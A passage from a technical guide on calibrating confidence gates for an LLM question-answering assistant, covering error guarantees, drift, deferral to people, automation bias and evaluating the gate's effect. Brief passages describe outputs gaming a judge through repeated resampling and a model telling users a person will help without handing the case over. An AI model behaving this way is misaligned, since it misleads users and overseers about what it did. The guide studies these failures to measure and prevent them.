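Adding 1 counts the next draft as if it were wrong and released. In the example, a threshold of 0.70 gives 31/1,001, so the team can promise that at most 3.1% of questions will get a wrong answer. The team can try any number of thresholds, because lowering the threshold can only add wrong answers.

The error rate among released answers, however, can rise or fall as more drafts are released, because each right draft lowers it and each wrong one raises it. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, built a small counterexample to an earlier method that took the most permissive threshold that looked acceptable. With 25 calibration answers and a 20% target, the exact error rate was 20.8%. The excess is small, but it shows that the method has no general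 guarantee.

The conformal rule's guarantee is also weaker. It holds only on average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn, so the team's particular threshold may miss the target. Learn-then-Test guarantees that the chosen threshold meets the target, except for a 5% chance of an unlucky calibration set. That guarantee is more useful to a team that calibrates once and leaves the gate running for months.

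### Coverage and achieved error rates

Dong and Shinnou calibrated gates for seven open models, using semantic entropy over ten samples as the score. They repeated each calibration on 100 random splits of the data. With a 5% target and the Clopper–Pearson bound, five of the models gave these results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

| Model | Errors without a gate | Coverage | Errors per released answer | Splits with no valid threshold |
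|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 4.0% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 71.6% | 4.2% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 39.0% | 3.7% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 3.8% | 34 |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 29.9% | 5.7% | 99 |

The models are old, but the pattern is useful. Halving Qwen2.5-14B's 9% error rate meant withholding over a third of its answers. Llama started with more errors but still released more answers, presumably because semantic entropy better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. For Vicuna, the method found no valid threshold in 99 of 100 splits, which is the correct result when the evidence can't support one. The choice of bound also mattered. With Hoeffding's bound, calibration failed for Llama in 52 splits instead of none.

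These are averages, but a guarantee applies to individual calibrations. At a 10% target, the achieved rate for another model, OpenChat-3.5, averaged 9.2% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so perhaps one split in six exceeded the target, though Dong and Shinnou do not report the actual number. Some of that excess is due to chance variation in the test half of the data.

Wang and colleagues show the downside of caution at a 20% target. Their own method first certifies a safe threshold on separate labels, then loosens it by a limited amount.

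| Test and model | Uncertified threshold: coverage, errors | Wang and colleagues' method: coverage, errors |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 99.96%, 16.0% | 77.5%, 7.8% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8%, 20.2% | 39.0%, 10.4% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | 37.0%, 20.2% | 5.8%, 10.5% |

In the first row, the certified threshold withheld more than a fifth of the answers unnecessarily, because Qwen2.5-32B's error rate on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, was already below the 20% target without a gate. On TriviaQA, the uncertified method's error rate was just above the target. Wang and colleagues also report that Learn-then-Test released more answers than their method in 51 of 60 comparisons, which makes it the better first choice for most teams.

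### When questions change

All these guarantees assume that future questions, documents and drafts resemble the calibration set. Suppose the company changes many of its policies at once and the assistant's error rate before the gate doubles from 10% to 20%. The gate still catches 70% of wrong drafts and blocks 8% of right ones. Per thousand questions, it now releases 736 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so errors per released answer rise from 3.5% to

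60/796 = 7.5%.

The gate works exactly as well as before, but the 5% guarantee no longer holds. To get the error rate below 5% again, the team would have to raise the threshold to 0.80. At that threshold, 4.6% of released answers would be wrong and coverage would be 69%, down from 85.8% before the change.

The cost rule now sets the threshold too low as well. The odds that an average draft is right have fallen from 9 to 1 to 4 to 1, so the odds for every draft are now 4/9 of what its score implies. A draft with a calibrated probability of 0.9 is now right only 80% of the time. To release only drafts with at least a 90% chance of being right, the team would have to require a score of at least 0.953 on the old scale.

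A shift can also make a gate too strict. *Green SARC* (2026) reports an example from another task, limiting the cost of AI agents. A conformal cutoff calibrated on short conversations was meant to cover 90% of cases, but on long conversations it covered 98.8% and rejected work needlessly. Adjusting the cutoff slightly after each outcome brought coverage back to 90.0%. This method is hard to use for an answer gate, because an agent's cost is known as soon as it finishes, but somebody has to check an answer to know whether it was wrong.

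Saeed and colleagues tested certified thresholds under shifts that the calibration data did not include. Their models chose among fixed options instead of writing answers, and the thresholds were meant to keep the error rate at or below 10% with 90% confidence. With a score trained to predict errors, the error rate exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, depending on the model. With the model's highest option probability as the score, it exceeded 10% in 5 to 15 tests. Confidence of 90% would allow about 2.7 failures, so the trained score reduced the number of failures but did not preserve the guarantee.

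### Guarantees for groups

Even when nothing shifts, the guarantee covers an average over all users. In the example, the assistant gets 19% of high-risk questions (tax, visas and dismissal) wrong and 9% of the rest. If the gate has the same catch and false-block rates in both groups, errors per released answer are 7.1% for the high-risk questions and 3.1% for the others. The overall rate is still 3.5%, so a certificate that it is below 5% is true, even though the rate for high-risk questions is above 5%.

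Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured how badly a single threshold can fail when the mix of questions changes. They calibrated it on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions from ARC-Challenge, with a 10% target at 95% confidence, and then tested it on a mix in which half the questions were hard. The table gives the share of 500 trials in which the error rate exceeded the target:

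| Model | One threshold | A threshold for each difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15% | 11% |

Salem and colleagues sorted the questions by the same score the gate used, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they sorted them by a different model's score, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, while the separate thresholds failed in 2% to 7%.

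The single threshold also failed in 9% to 11% of trials without any shift, about twice the permitted 5%. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration set. Choosing among 100 thresholds without a correction would also raise the failure rate, as would random variation in the test half.

Each group's threshold has its own risk of failure, so a claim about every group at once needs another Bonferroni correction, which Salem and colleagues' full method includes. The method first checks an answer against the threshold for the question's narrow group and, if that doesn't release the answer, against the threshold for the wider group. It had no failures in 500 trials for Qwen and Llama, but coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama. Only about 2% of released answers were wrong, far below the 10% allowed, so the method withheld many answers that the target would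 have permitted. Gemma, whose scores ranked its answers poorly, released 8.4% of them.

Small groups are hard to certify because each one needs many labeled answers. To claim an error rate below 2% for five groups at once, with 95% confidence overall, a team needs 228 released answers from each group with no errors, or 1,140 in total. The example's calibration set contains only 100 high-risk questions. At a threshold of 0.80, the gate would release about 70 of them, with 3 errors. That is an error rate of about 4%, but the 95% upper bound would be nearly 11%. Because 4% is so close to the 5% target, the team would have to label roughly 4,000 high-risk questions to show that the group meets it.

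A stricter threshold for one group also gives that group fewer answers. With thresholds of 0.80 for high-risk questions and 0.70 for the rest, the assistant would answer about 70% of questions about tax, visas and dismissal and 86% of the others. That may be the right choice if high-risk errors do more harm. If a wrong visa answer does 50 times as much harm as a deferral, the cost rule requires a draft to have at least a 0.98 probability of being correct. If that ratio is the same for both groups and the score is calibrated within each, the cost rule gives them the same threshold, but their error rates will still differ. The team has to decide whether it wants equal error rates or wants to treat equally reliable drafts the same way.

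The groups in these experiments are difficulty levels, not groups of people. A team has to check its own logs to find out whether a gate withholds more answers from, say, employees who write in a second language.

### Checking for drift

Some checks, such as tracking coverage, need no labels. When the error rate in the example doubles, coverage falls from 85.8% to 79.6%. With 1,000 questions a week, chance moves coverage by only about one point, so a six-point fall would stand out in the first week. It also helps to track the mix of topics. Saeed and colleagues compared how often their models chose each option in the latest 50 decisions with how often they had chosen it before. This test detected 95% to 99% of changes in how common each correct option was, which tests based on confidence or on the inputs had missed.

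No such check can detect the stale page, because the questions, the drafts and their scores stayed the same when the limit changed. Someone will notice the error only by grading recent answers against the current policy.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of human grades needed by combining them with a judge's grades. Before launch, the team calculates an upper bound on the normal error rate and chooses a tolerance. In each period, it estimates the current error rate from the judge's grades and corrects the estimate with a few new human grades, as in prediction-powered inference. It then averages all the estimates since launch and calculates a lower bound on that average. The alarm sounds when this lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

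The bounds allow for repeated checking, so the team can look every week and still keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below, say, 5%. This guarantee holds even if the judge is inaccurate, but a poor judge widens the bounds and delays the alarm.

The average since launch responds slowly to a rise in errors if the system has run well for a long time. Suppose errors per released answer stay at 3.5% for 26 weeks and then jump to 7.5%, and the tolerance is one percentage point. Even if the team knew the true rates exactly, the average would take nine more weeks to pass 4.5%. Restarting the average every month or quarter would shorten the delay, but each restart would add a new chance of a false alarm.

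### Recalibrating

An alarm is one reason to recalibrate, and any change to the model, the prompt or the search index is another. Salem and colleagues kept a threshold with a 10% error target and changed only the prompt, asking Qwen3-4B to reason step by step. The error rate among released answers rose to 20.3%. Recalibrating lowered it to 6.7% but also reduced coverage from 67.4% to 36.0%. Rewording the prompt in a formal style made almost no difference, and the error rate was 7.8% both before and after recalibration. Since it is hard to predict which prompt changes will make a threshold invalid, the checks before releasing a new prompt should include the threshold.

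Until new labels arrive, the team can switch to a stricter threshold. Saeed and colleagues certify one threshold on ordinary data and another on deliberately shifted data, then keep the stricter one for emergencies. In their experiments, using signs of drift to choose the threshold for each question made little difference, so the precaution has little downside but its benefit is unproven.

A few hundred labels may be enough for a new threshold. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama from one multiple-choice test to another, the old threshold released 28.8% of answers. Thresholds set from new labels alone gave the following coverage:

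| New labels | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 27.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% |
| 250 | 68.2% |
| 500 | 70.4% |

With 25 labels no threshold can pass, because showing an error rate below 10% takes at least 29 answers, even if all of them are correct. Adding the old labels to the new ones made the results worse with 100 or more labels. In a second experiment, which moved from one set of open questions to another, no threshold passed even with 500 new labels. Recalibration can restore the accuracy of released answers but does not always restore coverage, as Alves and Vermeersch found when they applied their probe to unfamiliar questions.

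The calibration labels have to be accurate. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of them at random, coverage for Qwen3-4B fell from 84.9% to 56.6%, and at 10% it fell to 8.5%. Most answers are right, so most random mistakes mark a right answer as wrong and make the gate stricter. Grading by an uncorrected judge has the same effect. The judge in the example would flag about 65 of the 858 released answers, or 7.6%, so the team would reject a threshold that meets its 5% target. Marking wrong answers as right is more dangerous. If labellers mark the outdated "20 days" as right, the team will certify a threshold that releases it.

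## Deciding what happens to a withheld answer

At a threshold of 0.70, the gate in the example withholds 142 of 1,000 drafts, of which 70 are wrong and 72 are right. The employees who asked those questions still need answers. A team can respond in at least seven ways, and it can use several in sequence. For example, it can search again, then try a stronger model, and only then pass the question to a colleague.

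| Route | Cost | Delay | New error it can introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "I don't know" | Almost none for the operator | None | The user guesses, or reads the notice as a "no" |
| Show the sources without an answer | The user's reading time | None | The user relies on an outdated page |
| Ask a clarifying question | One more exchange | Until the user replies | The user gives up or supplies a wrong detail |
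| Retry | A draft and a check per attempt | Seconds per attempt | A wrong draft passes by luck |
| Rewrite the unsupported part | At least one model call | Seconds | A true statement changes to match a wrong source |
| Use a stronger model | A more expensive model call | Seconds | The stronger model repeats what a wrong page states |
| Defer to a person | Staff time | Minutes to days | The person makes a mistake or accepts a wrong draft |

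### Leaving the question with the user

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that a user who is told "I don't know" is no worse off than one with no assistant. In the study, 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure in written cases. When the AI's predictions were mostly wrong, clinicians made the right decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the predictions.

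For about half the clinicians, the system hid those predictions and displayed a message saying that the model had deferred to them. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians failed to give a needed treatment significantly more often than they had without AI. They had all confirmed beforehand that they understood a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, so a careful explanation may not be enough. An employee could also take "no reliable answer" to mean that no rule exists. The notice should at least say that a rule may exist and whom to ask.

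Showing the sources without an answer lets her look for the answer herself, and she may notice that a page is two years old. But if the search found only the outdated page and it has no date, she will read "20 days" there and believe it.

A clarifying question helps when the gate withholds an answer because the question is ambiguous, for example when the limit depends on which country the employee works in. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the British bank NatWest that questions customers about disputed payments before choosing a specialist team. In about 3,000 simulated cases, its classifications were 20.0% to 30.6% more accurate than those of the bank's phone menu, depending on the model. The gain was 16.0% when the bank's experts tested it. The paper doesn't separate the effect of the questions from that of a better classifier,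 and simulated customers may be more patient than real ones.

Systems may also ask users for clarification too rarely. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, replayed real requests through a new version of Airbnb's support assistant. In 6,945 cases, the old version had picked a particular booking or listing and the new one declined to. The new version asked a clarifying question in only 1.4% of these cases and passed 3.9% to a person. It gave a correct general answer in 48%, and its answers in the remaining 47% were not fully correct.

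### Retrying until a draft passes

A second attempt can help if something changes first, such as a new search that finds the current page. Drafting again from the same passages and releasing the first draft that passes the check is dangerous, because each attempt is another chance for a wrong draft to pass.

Suppose every draft answer to a question is wrong and the gate misses 30% of wrong drafts, independently on each attempt. The chance that it stops three drafts in a row is 0.7³, or 34%, so with three attempts a wrong answer reaches the user 66% of the time. That figure is lower if the misses are correlated. If the model keeps writing the same wrong answer and the gate keeps giving it the same score, the chance stays at 30%.

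In the example, suppose the model gets the same 100 questions wrong on every attempt and the other 900 right. With up to three attempts and independent scores, users would see nearly all 900 right answers, but also 66 wrong ones instead of 30. Coverage would rise from 85.8% to 96.5%, and the share of released answers that are wrong would rise from 3.5% to 6.8%. A threshold certified at 5% on single drafts would no longer meet its target. The team should calibrate the threshold on what the whole procedure releases, including retries. To keep the chance of releasing a wrong answer to one of the 100 questions at 30% over three independent attempts, the gate could miss only 11% of wrong drafts on each attempt.

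Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this problem in computer programming. They had models write programs repeatedly until one passed a short set of tests, then ran a much longer set to check whether it worked. Problems that took many attempts tended to be harder, and programs that passed on those problems were more likely to be faulty. The researchers gave one point for a working program and deducted points for a faulty one that passed. Even when they treated computing as free, the number of attempts that gave the best score was often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero. The models are outdated, but a test that sometimes passes faulty work creates the same problem for newer ones.

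Varshney and Baral (2023), in *Post-Abstention*, asked whether a second attempt is any better than lowering the threshold. This is early work with a tiny model (11 million parameters) that picks its answer out of a given passage. When the system abstained, a second model re-scored the ten best candidate answers, and the system released the top one if its combined score now passed. At one threshold on SQuAD, the results were:

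| System | Coverage | Errors per released answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 62.6% | 19.9% |
| With the second attempt | 72.4% | 21.8% |
| Lower threshold, no second attempt | 72.4% | 22.6% |

The second attempt beat a lower threshold by less than a percentage point, and about a third of the answers it added were wrong. At a slightly lower threshold, it released 1,110 of the 3,411 withheld answers and changed 186 of them. The changes raised the number of right answers among those 186 from 87 to 116, although they also made some right answers wrong.

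Varshney and Baral also tried asking each question in ten other wordings. Using an answer's highest confidence across the wordings, instead of its average, released more answers but raised the error rate considerably. Like retrying until a draft passes, taking the highest of ten scores gives a wrong answer more chances to pass.

### Rewriting the unsupported part

Rewriting keeps the supported parts of a draft and changes the rest. *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; presented at the NAACL conference in April 2025) describes an early example at Microsoft. Three small detectors compare an output with its source document to find hallucinations, defined here as statements that the source does not support, and GPT-4 rewrites what they flag.

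In a month of production statistics, the service blocked 3.2% of outputs when it could only detect hallucinations and 0.58% when it could also rewrite them. This 82% drop shows that the service withheld fewer outputs, but not that users saw fewer hallucinations. In a separate human check of 630 summary points, the service flagged 25, of which 15 contained hallucinations, and rewriting fixed 10 of those 15. With so few cases, the true repair rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 85%.

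A more thorough rewrite uses more tokens. On another test set, a prompt that analysed and rewrote the whole text fixed 66% of hallucinations by GPT-4's own count and used 587 output tokens on average. A prompt that rewrote only the flagged sentences fixed 45% with 130 tokens. Few outputs needed rewriting, so the median delay hardly changed, but the 98th percentile rose from 2.4 to 7.1 seconds.

The other 10 of the 25 flags were false alarms, and the paper does not report what rewriting did to those statements. A rewriter that acts on every flag without checking it, like the one in *Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations* (2023), would change them too. This is particularly harmful when the source is wrong. If the search returns the stale page and the model drafts "30 days", which is true but not supported by that page, the rewriter will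 change it to "20 days", and a groundedness gate will then release the wrong answer.

### Using a stronger model

Running a stronger model is usually a better use of computing than retrying many times with a weak one. Stroebl and colleagues found that many weaker models, even with unlimited retries, could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of their programs that passed the tests were faulty.

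One drawback of sending withheld questions to a larger model is delay. When Airbnb compared models for writing support replies, Claude Opus 4 was right on 94.8% of synthetic questions, and the smaller Qwen model that the company chose was right on 92.1%. According to Zhao and colleagues, one reply in ten took longer than 17.8 seconds with Claude and longer than 5.5 seconds with Qwen, though both models are now old. Because only the withheld questions go to the larger model, a team can accept a longer delay than it could if every question went there.

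The stronger model's answers need a gate too. Suppose the model gets 85 of the 142 withheld questions right, and the gate still catches 70% of wrong drafts and blocks 8% of right ones. The gate then releases another 78 right answers and 17 wrong ones. Users now see 906 right answers and 47 wrong ones, and only 47 questions go to people. The error rate among released answers rises from 3.5% to 4.9% because the second model faces harder questions. To keep it at 3.5%, the team would need a stricter threshold for the second model.

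### Counting errors to the end of the case

If the assistant instead defers all 142 questions to people, users also see the errors those people make. People who err on 5% of the questions add about 7 wrong answers to the 30 that the gate released, so the whole system errs on 3.7% of questions. If they err on 20%, they add about 28, and the total is 5.8%. Both rates are lower than the 10% without a gate, but a team that reported only the gate's 3.0% would undercount its service's errors.

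Human error also changes which threshold is best:

| Threshold | Wrong answers released | Questions deferred | Total error rate if people err on 5% | Total error rate if people err on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6 | 434 | 2.8% | 9.3% |
| 0.80 | 16 | 244 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| 0.70 | 30 | 142 | 3.7% | 5.8% |
| 0.50 | 60 | 67 | 6.3% | 7.3% |
| None | 100 | 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

If staff get 20% of questions wrong, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 increases the total number of wrong answers. Staff receive 102 more questions and get about 20 of them wrong, whereas only 14 of the assistant's drafts for those questions were wrong. The table uses the same human error rate for every question. The questions that are hardest for the assistant may also be hard for staff, so the team should measure human error on deferred questions.

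### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, a system chooses between the model's answer and an expert's for each question by comparing their expected errors. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) explains that the expert may be a person or another model, and that consulting one is justified when the expected reduction in error is worth more than the fee.

The cost rule for setting a threshold assumed that people are always right. If the person has probability *h* of being wrong, deferring costs *D* + *hW* on average instead of *D*, and the system should release a draft when

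*p* > 1 − *h* − *D*/*W*.

With *W* = 10 and *D* = 1, the required probability falls from 0.90 for someone who never errs to 0.85 for someone who errs on 5% of questions, and to 0.70 for someone who errs on 20%. In the example, drafts with scores between 0.70 and 0.80 are right 86.3% of the time, so they are worth releasing if the colleague errs on 5% of questions. The total cost is then 513 at a threshold of 0.70 and 526 at 0.80, so the 0.70 threshold, which looked slightly too lenient before, is now the better choice.

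A learned policy estimates *p* and *h* separately for each question or topic. It might defer visa questions to a specialist who rarely errs, but release equally doubtful answers about office equipment because the general help desk is no more accurate than the system. Learning such a policy requires graded human answers as well as graded drafts, but few services routinely grade their staff's answers.

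A person will not always answer better than the model. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomised trials in which physicians with access to a language model did not automatically outperform the model alone. The trials covered all cases, not just those where the model was unsure, so they don't show that deferral fails.

### When staff are busy

Deferral also takes time that staff may not have. If each deferred question took a colleague 4.5 minutes, 142 questions would take nearly 11 hours. A question that joins a long queue delays every question behind it.

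*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds this delay to the cost of deferral. Its system defers when the expected cost of a model error exceeds the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the extra waiting. In the cost rule, *D* rises with the backlog. With the same costs and an infallible expert, a backlog that adds 2 to the cost of each deferral lowers the required probability from 0.90 to 0.70. The service therefore releases more of the doubtful answers when staff are busiest, and it releases all of them once the queue is full. A question-answering service can abstain then instead, which is safer if the draft is probably wrong.

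The system estimates the model's accuracy from the experts' answers, but it receives those only for deferred questions. If it overestimates accuracy for some kind of answer early on, it stops deferring such answers and so gets no expert answers that could correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues prevent this by using a cautious lower bound on accuracy in place of the observed accuracy. By their formula, for a run of 1,000 questions, 19 right answers among 20 reviewed count as an accuracy of 53%, and 190 among 200 count as 86%. The system therefore defers heavily at first and needs the most staff then.

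Tests of the method used mathematics and medical questions. Accounting for the queue made a large difference when experts fell behind and none when they cleared each question before the next arrived. The analysis assumes that experts are always right, so it accounts for their limited capacity but not their errors.

### Reviewers who see the draft

People tend to accept what they are shown, so a reviewer who is given the withheld draft may miss its errors, even if sharing it seems efficient. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The first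 ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so these figures probably don't carry over directly to ordinary practice.

Adding citations to AI answers does not stop people from accepting wrong ones. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI answer with citations and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But among physicians who were right at first and saw a wrong AI answer, 15 of 23 gave up their own answer when they thought a citation supported the AI's, compared with 2 of 25 when they didn't. The physicians themselves judged whether the citations supported the AI's answer, so the difference may partly reflect how convincing each wrong answer was.

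Such a benefit depends on the AI usually being right, but in the example almost half of the withheld drafts are wrong. Overall, when the AI was wrong, physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues who had started with the right answer abandoned it 35% of the time. When the AI was right, those who had started with a wrong answer corrected it 64% of the time. If colleagues would get 5% of the 142 questions wrong on their own, those rates would give about 27 errors on the 70 wrong drafts and 1 on the 72 right ones. Seeing the drafts would raise the colleagues' error rate from 5% to about 20%, and the whole system's from 3.7% to 5.8%. This is only a rough illustration, because questions about leave policy differ from dermatology cases.

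Review by experts can work well. In a randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the model's responses. The cardiologists usually identified these hallucinations, and they made fewer errors overall when working with the model. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a finding that significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after people corrected notes made by speech recognition. Missing information was harder to spot than wrong information, and in simulations clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft.

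Drafts may not save much time either. In pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians seldom used AI-drafted replies to patients, nearly always edited those they used, and did not consistently save time. When a gate has rejected a draft, a sensible default is to send the reviewer the question and the sources without the draft.

### Offers of help and actual handoffs

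The number of times an assistant offers to fetch a person is a poor measure of how many cases people handle. In their September 2026 paper, Zhao and colleagues report a randomised test of Airbnb's new assistant, with 1,328 users on the old version and 1,346 on the new one by its final day, 5 March 2026:

| Measure | Old version | New version | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that route the user to a person at the user's request | 5.60% | 3.08% | −45% |
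| Replies that offer to connect the user to a person | 9.56% | 2.49% | −74% |
| Actual handoffs | 8.56% | 8.20% | −4% |

The drop in both kinds of message is too large to be due to chance. But the number of cases reaching staff barely changed, so a team that counted only messages would greatly overestimate how much it had reduced its staff's work. Zhao and colleagues take the steady handoff rate as evidence that the new version did not keep users from reaching a person. That is plausible, but they give no margin of error for the rate, and handoffs could have fallen for some kinds of problem and risen for others without changing the average.

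The counts can differ partly because a model that writes its own replies can tell a user that an agent will help but not transfer the case. In Airbnb's new version, a separate component decides on each handoff and records the reason, and the model that writes the reply cannot start a handoff.

The team in the example should likewise log every offer, handoff and final answer. If 40 of the 142 employees gave up before a colleague replied, colleagues with a 5% error rate would give 5 wrong answers instead of 7. The whole system's error rate would fall from 3.7% to 3.5%, even though 40 people got no answer.

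## Testing whether the gate caused the drop

If hallucinations fall after a team switches on a gate, the team still has to show that the gate caused the drop. In the same month, a new model may have gone live, somebody may have deleted outdated pages, or employees may have asked easier questions. The team therefore needs to estimate how many false answers the same questions would have received without the gate. A hallucination here is again a false answer, whether or not the documents support it.

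It is usually hard to tell whether an intervention caused a change, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) explain in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* that risk scores in medicine or criminal justice exist to prompt actions, often ones meant to prevent the event the score predicts. If a hospital gives extra care to a patient with a high risk of readmission and she stays well, her record does not show whether the score was wrong or the care worked. An answer gate is easier to test because the draft exists before the gate acts, so a person can grade it even if no user ever saw it.

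### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the gate scores live answers and logs its decisions, but the system still releases every answer. Suppose labellers grade all 1,000 drafts in the example and find 100 wrong ones, 70 of which the gate would have withheld. Users got 100 wrong first answers and would have got 30 with the gate, so the gate would have reduced the share of questions that get a wrong first answer by 7.0 percentage points. A change in the model or the mix of questions can't explain the difference, because both figures come from the same drafts.

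Using the same drafts for both figures also takes fewer labels to reach the same precision. In a random sample of 400 drafts, about 28 would be both wrong and marked for withholding, which gives an effect of 7.0 percentage points with a margin of error of 2.5. Comparing 200 answers from users with the gate and 200 from users without it would give a margin of 4.8 points.

The method still works after the team switches on the gate, as long as the system keeps the withheld drafts. Labellers then grade a random sample of all drafts, both released and withheld.

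*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a shadow period for a related tool, a monitor that reads an AI agent system's output each day and looks for internal errors that have turned into plausible text. Once Wu switches the monitor from shadow to enforcing mode, its verdicts lower a quality score and alert a person, but it doesn't block anything in either mode. Before reading the shadow data, Wu set three conditions for the switch: no unrepaired pattern of false alarms, either one confirmed catch or a clean run, and almost no running cost on clean days.

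In the first live run, a rule against repetitive filler text raised false alarms on the star ratings in about ten sources, and would have done so every day. Wu fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor raised no alarms in the next 26 days or in the 12 observed days after the switch. The share of alarms that were justified was therefore zero divided by zero, which Wu reported as undefined, as the plan required, rather than as 100%. A period without alarms may mean that the monitor misses errors or that there were none to find. Code audits were also removing faults before they could affect any output.

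Wu found that the program that launched the monitor never read the switch's setting, so "on" would have left the monitor in shadow mode. After that was fixed, the first day's reports listed verdicts as affecting the score, but the software added them too late to change it. Automated tests had also been writing invented failures into the live log for about two months. This was one small system, studied by the person who runs it, but an answer gate could easily have the same faults. A team can test its gate by submitting a draft it knows is wrong. The user should see the notice when the gate is on and the draft when it is off.

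### Comparison with random withholding

Since even random withholding lowers errors per question, a fair test of the score compares it with withholding the same number of drafts at random:

| Drafts withheld | Wrong answers released | Errors per question | Errors per released answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 142 at random | 86 | 8.6% | 10.0% |
| 142 by score | 30 | 3.0% | 3.5% |

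Of the 7.0-point drop, 1.4 points come from answering fewer questions and 5.6 from the score's ability to pick out wrong drafts.

The team can make this comparison without withholding real answers at random. A computer can shuffle the scores among the labelled drafts, apply the threshold and count the wrong drafts that would be withheld. Over thousands of shuffles, the count would fall between about 8 and 21 in 95% of them, so chance can't explain a count of 70.

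Withholding answers by topic is a harder baseline to beat than withholding them at random. If the assistant withheld its answers to all 100 questions about tax, visas and dismissal, plus 42 others chosen at random, it would stop about 23 wrong drafts. The gate stops three times as many while withholding the same number of answers, which is a better argument for paying for it than a comparison with random withholding.

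### What happens after the first answer

Grading drafts can't show what users do after the gate withholds an answer. Suppose half of the 142 employees whose answers it withholds rephrase their question, and rephrasing doesn't change whether the assistant's answer is right. If the gate's second decision is independent of its first, about 10 more wrong answers and 33 more right ones get through. Users then receive 40 wrong answers instead of 30, so the gate cuts errors by 60%, not 70%. The team should also count the original and rephrased questions as one case. Counting 1,071 questions instead of 1,000 cases would make the error rate look slightly better, at 3.8% instead of 4.0%.

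Automatic retries and colleagues' mistakes also add errors, and some employees may stop asking questions. If everyone with a question about tax, visas or dismissal stopped asking because of the notices, the number of wrong answers released would fall from 30 to about 24 even though the gate worked no better, and those employees would get their answers elsewhere.

The gate also changes what users ask next. In shadow mode, the employee reads the wrong "20 days" and may ask how to book them, whereas with the gate on, she gets a notice and asks something else or nothing. The shadow log therefore shows the gate's effect on a conversation only up to the first answer it would have withheld.

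Releasing a small random sample of withheld answers can fill part of this gap. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk by Manapat about blocking fraudulent card payments, explains how Stripe estimates what would have happened without blocking. In his invented example, the system scores a million payments and marks 100,000 for blocking, but lets a random 5% of those through. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 prove fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 marked ones, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments were never marked, so the system catches about 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%.

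Stripe needs the random release because nobody learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. A company can count an answer gate's errors without random release, but could use it to learn whether employees act on wrong answers or notice them. At a 5% release rate, the gate in the example would release about 7 extra drafts per thousand questions, 3 or 4 of them wrong. Manapat recommends releasing more of the doubtful cases near the threshold and very few of the worst ones, then weighting each case by one divided by its chance of release. A company might reasonably exclude visa questions, but then its results wouldn't apply to them.

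### Why the gate's own judge cannot measure the result

Suppose a judge supplies the gate's scores, and the team later uses the same judge to count the released answers that score below the threshold of 0.70. The count will be zero because the gate has already withheld every such answer. The team could then report a hallucination rate of 0%, even though 30 of the 858 released answers are wrong. Random scores would also produce 0% if the team used the same ones for both the gate and the count. If the judge's scores vary between runs, a few released answers will score below 0.70 the second time, but their number measures the judge's inconsistency, not the error rate.

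*DoGMaTiQ* (2026) describes circular judgments, in which the model that wrote a text also scores it, and warns that they can happen by accident when two components share an underlying model or a similar prompt. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports that if wrong outputs can satisfy a judge, selecting outputs by its score will find them, which raises scores without improving quality. A gate that retries until a draft passes selects outputs in the same way.

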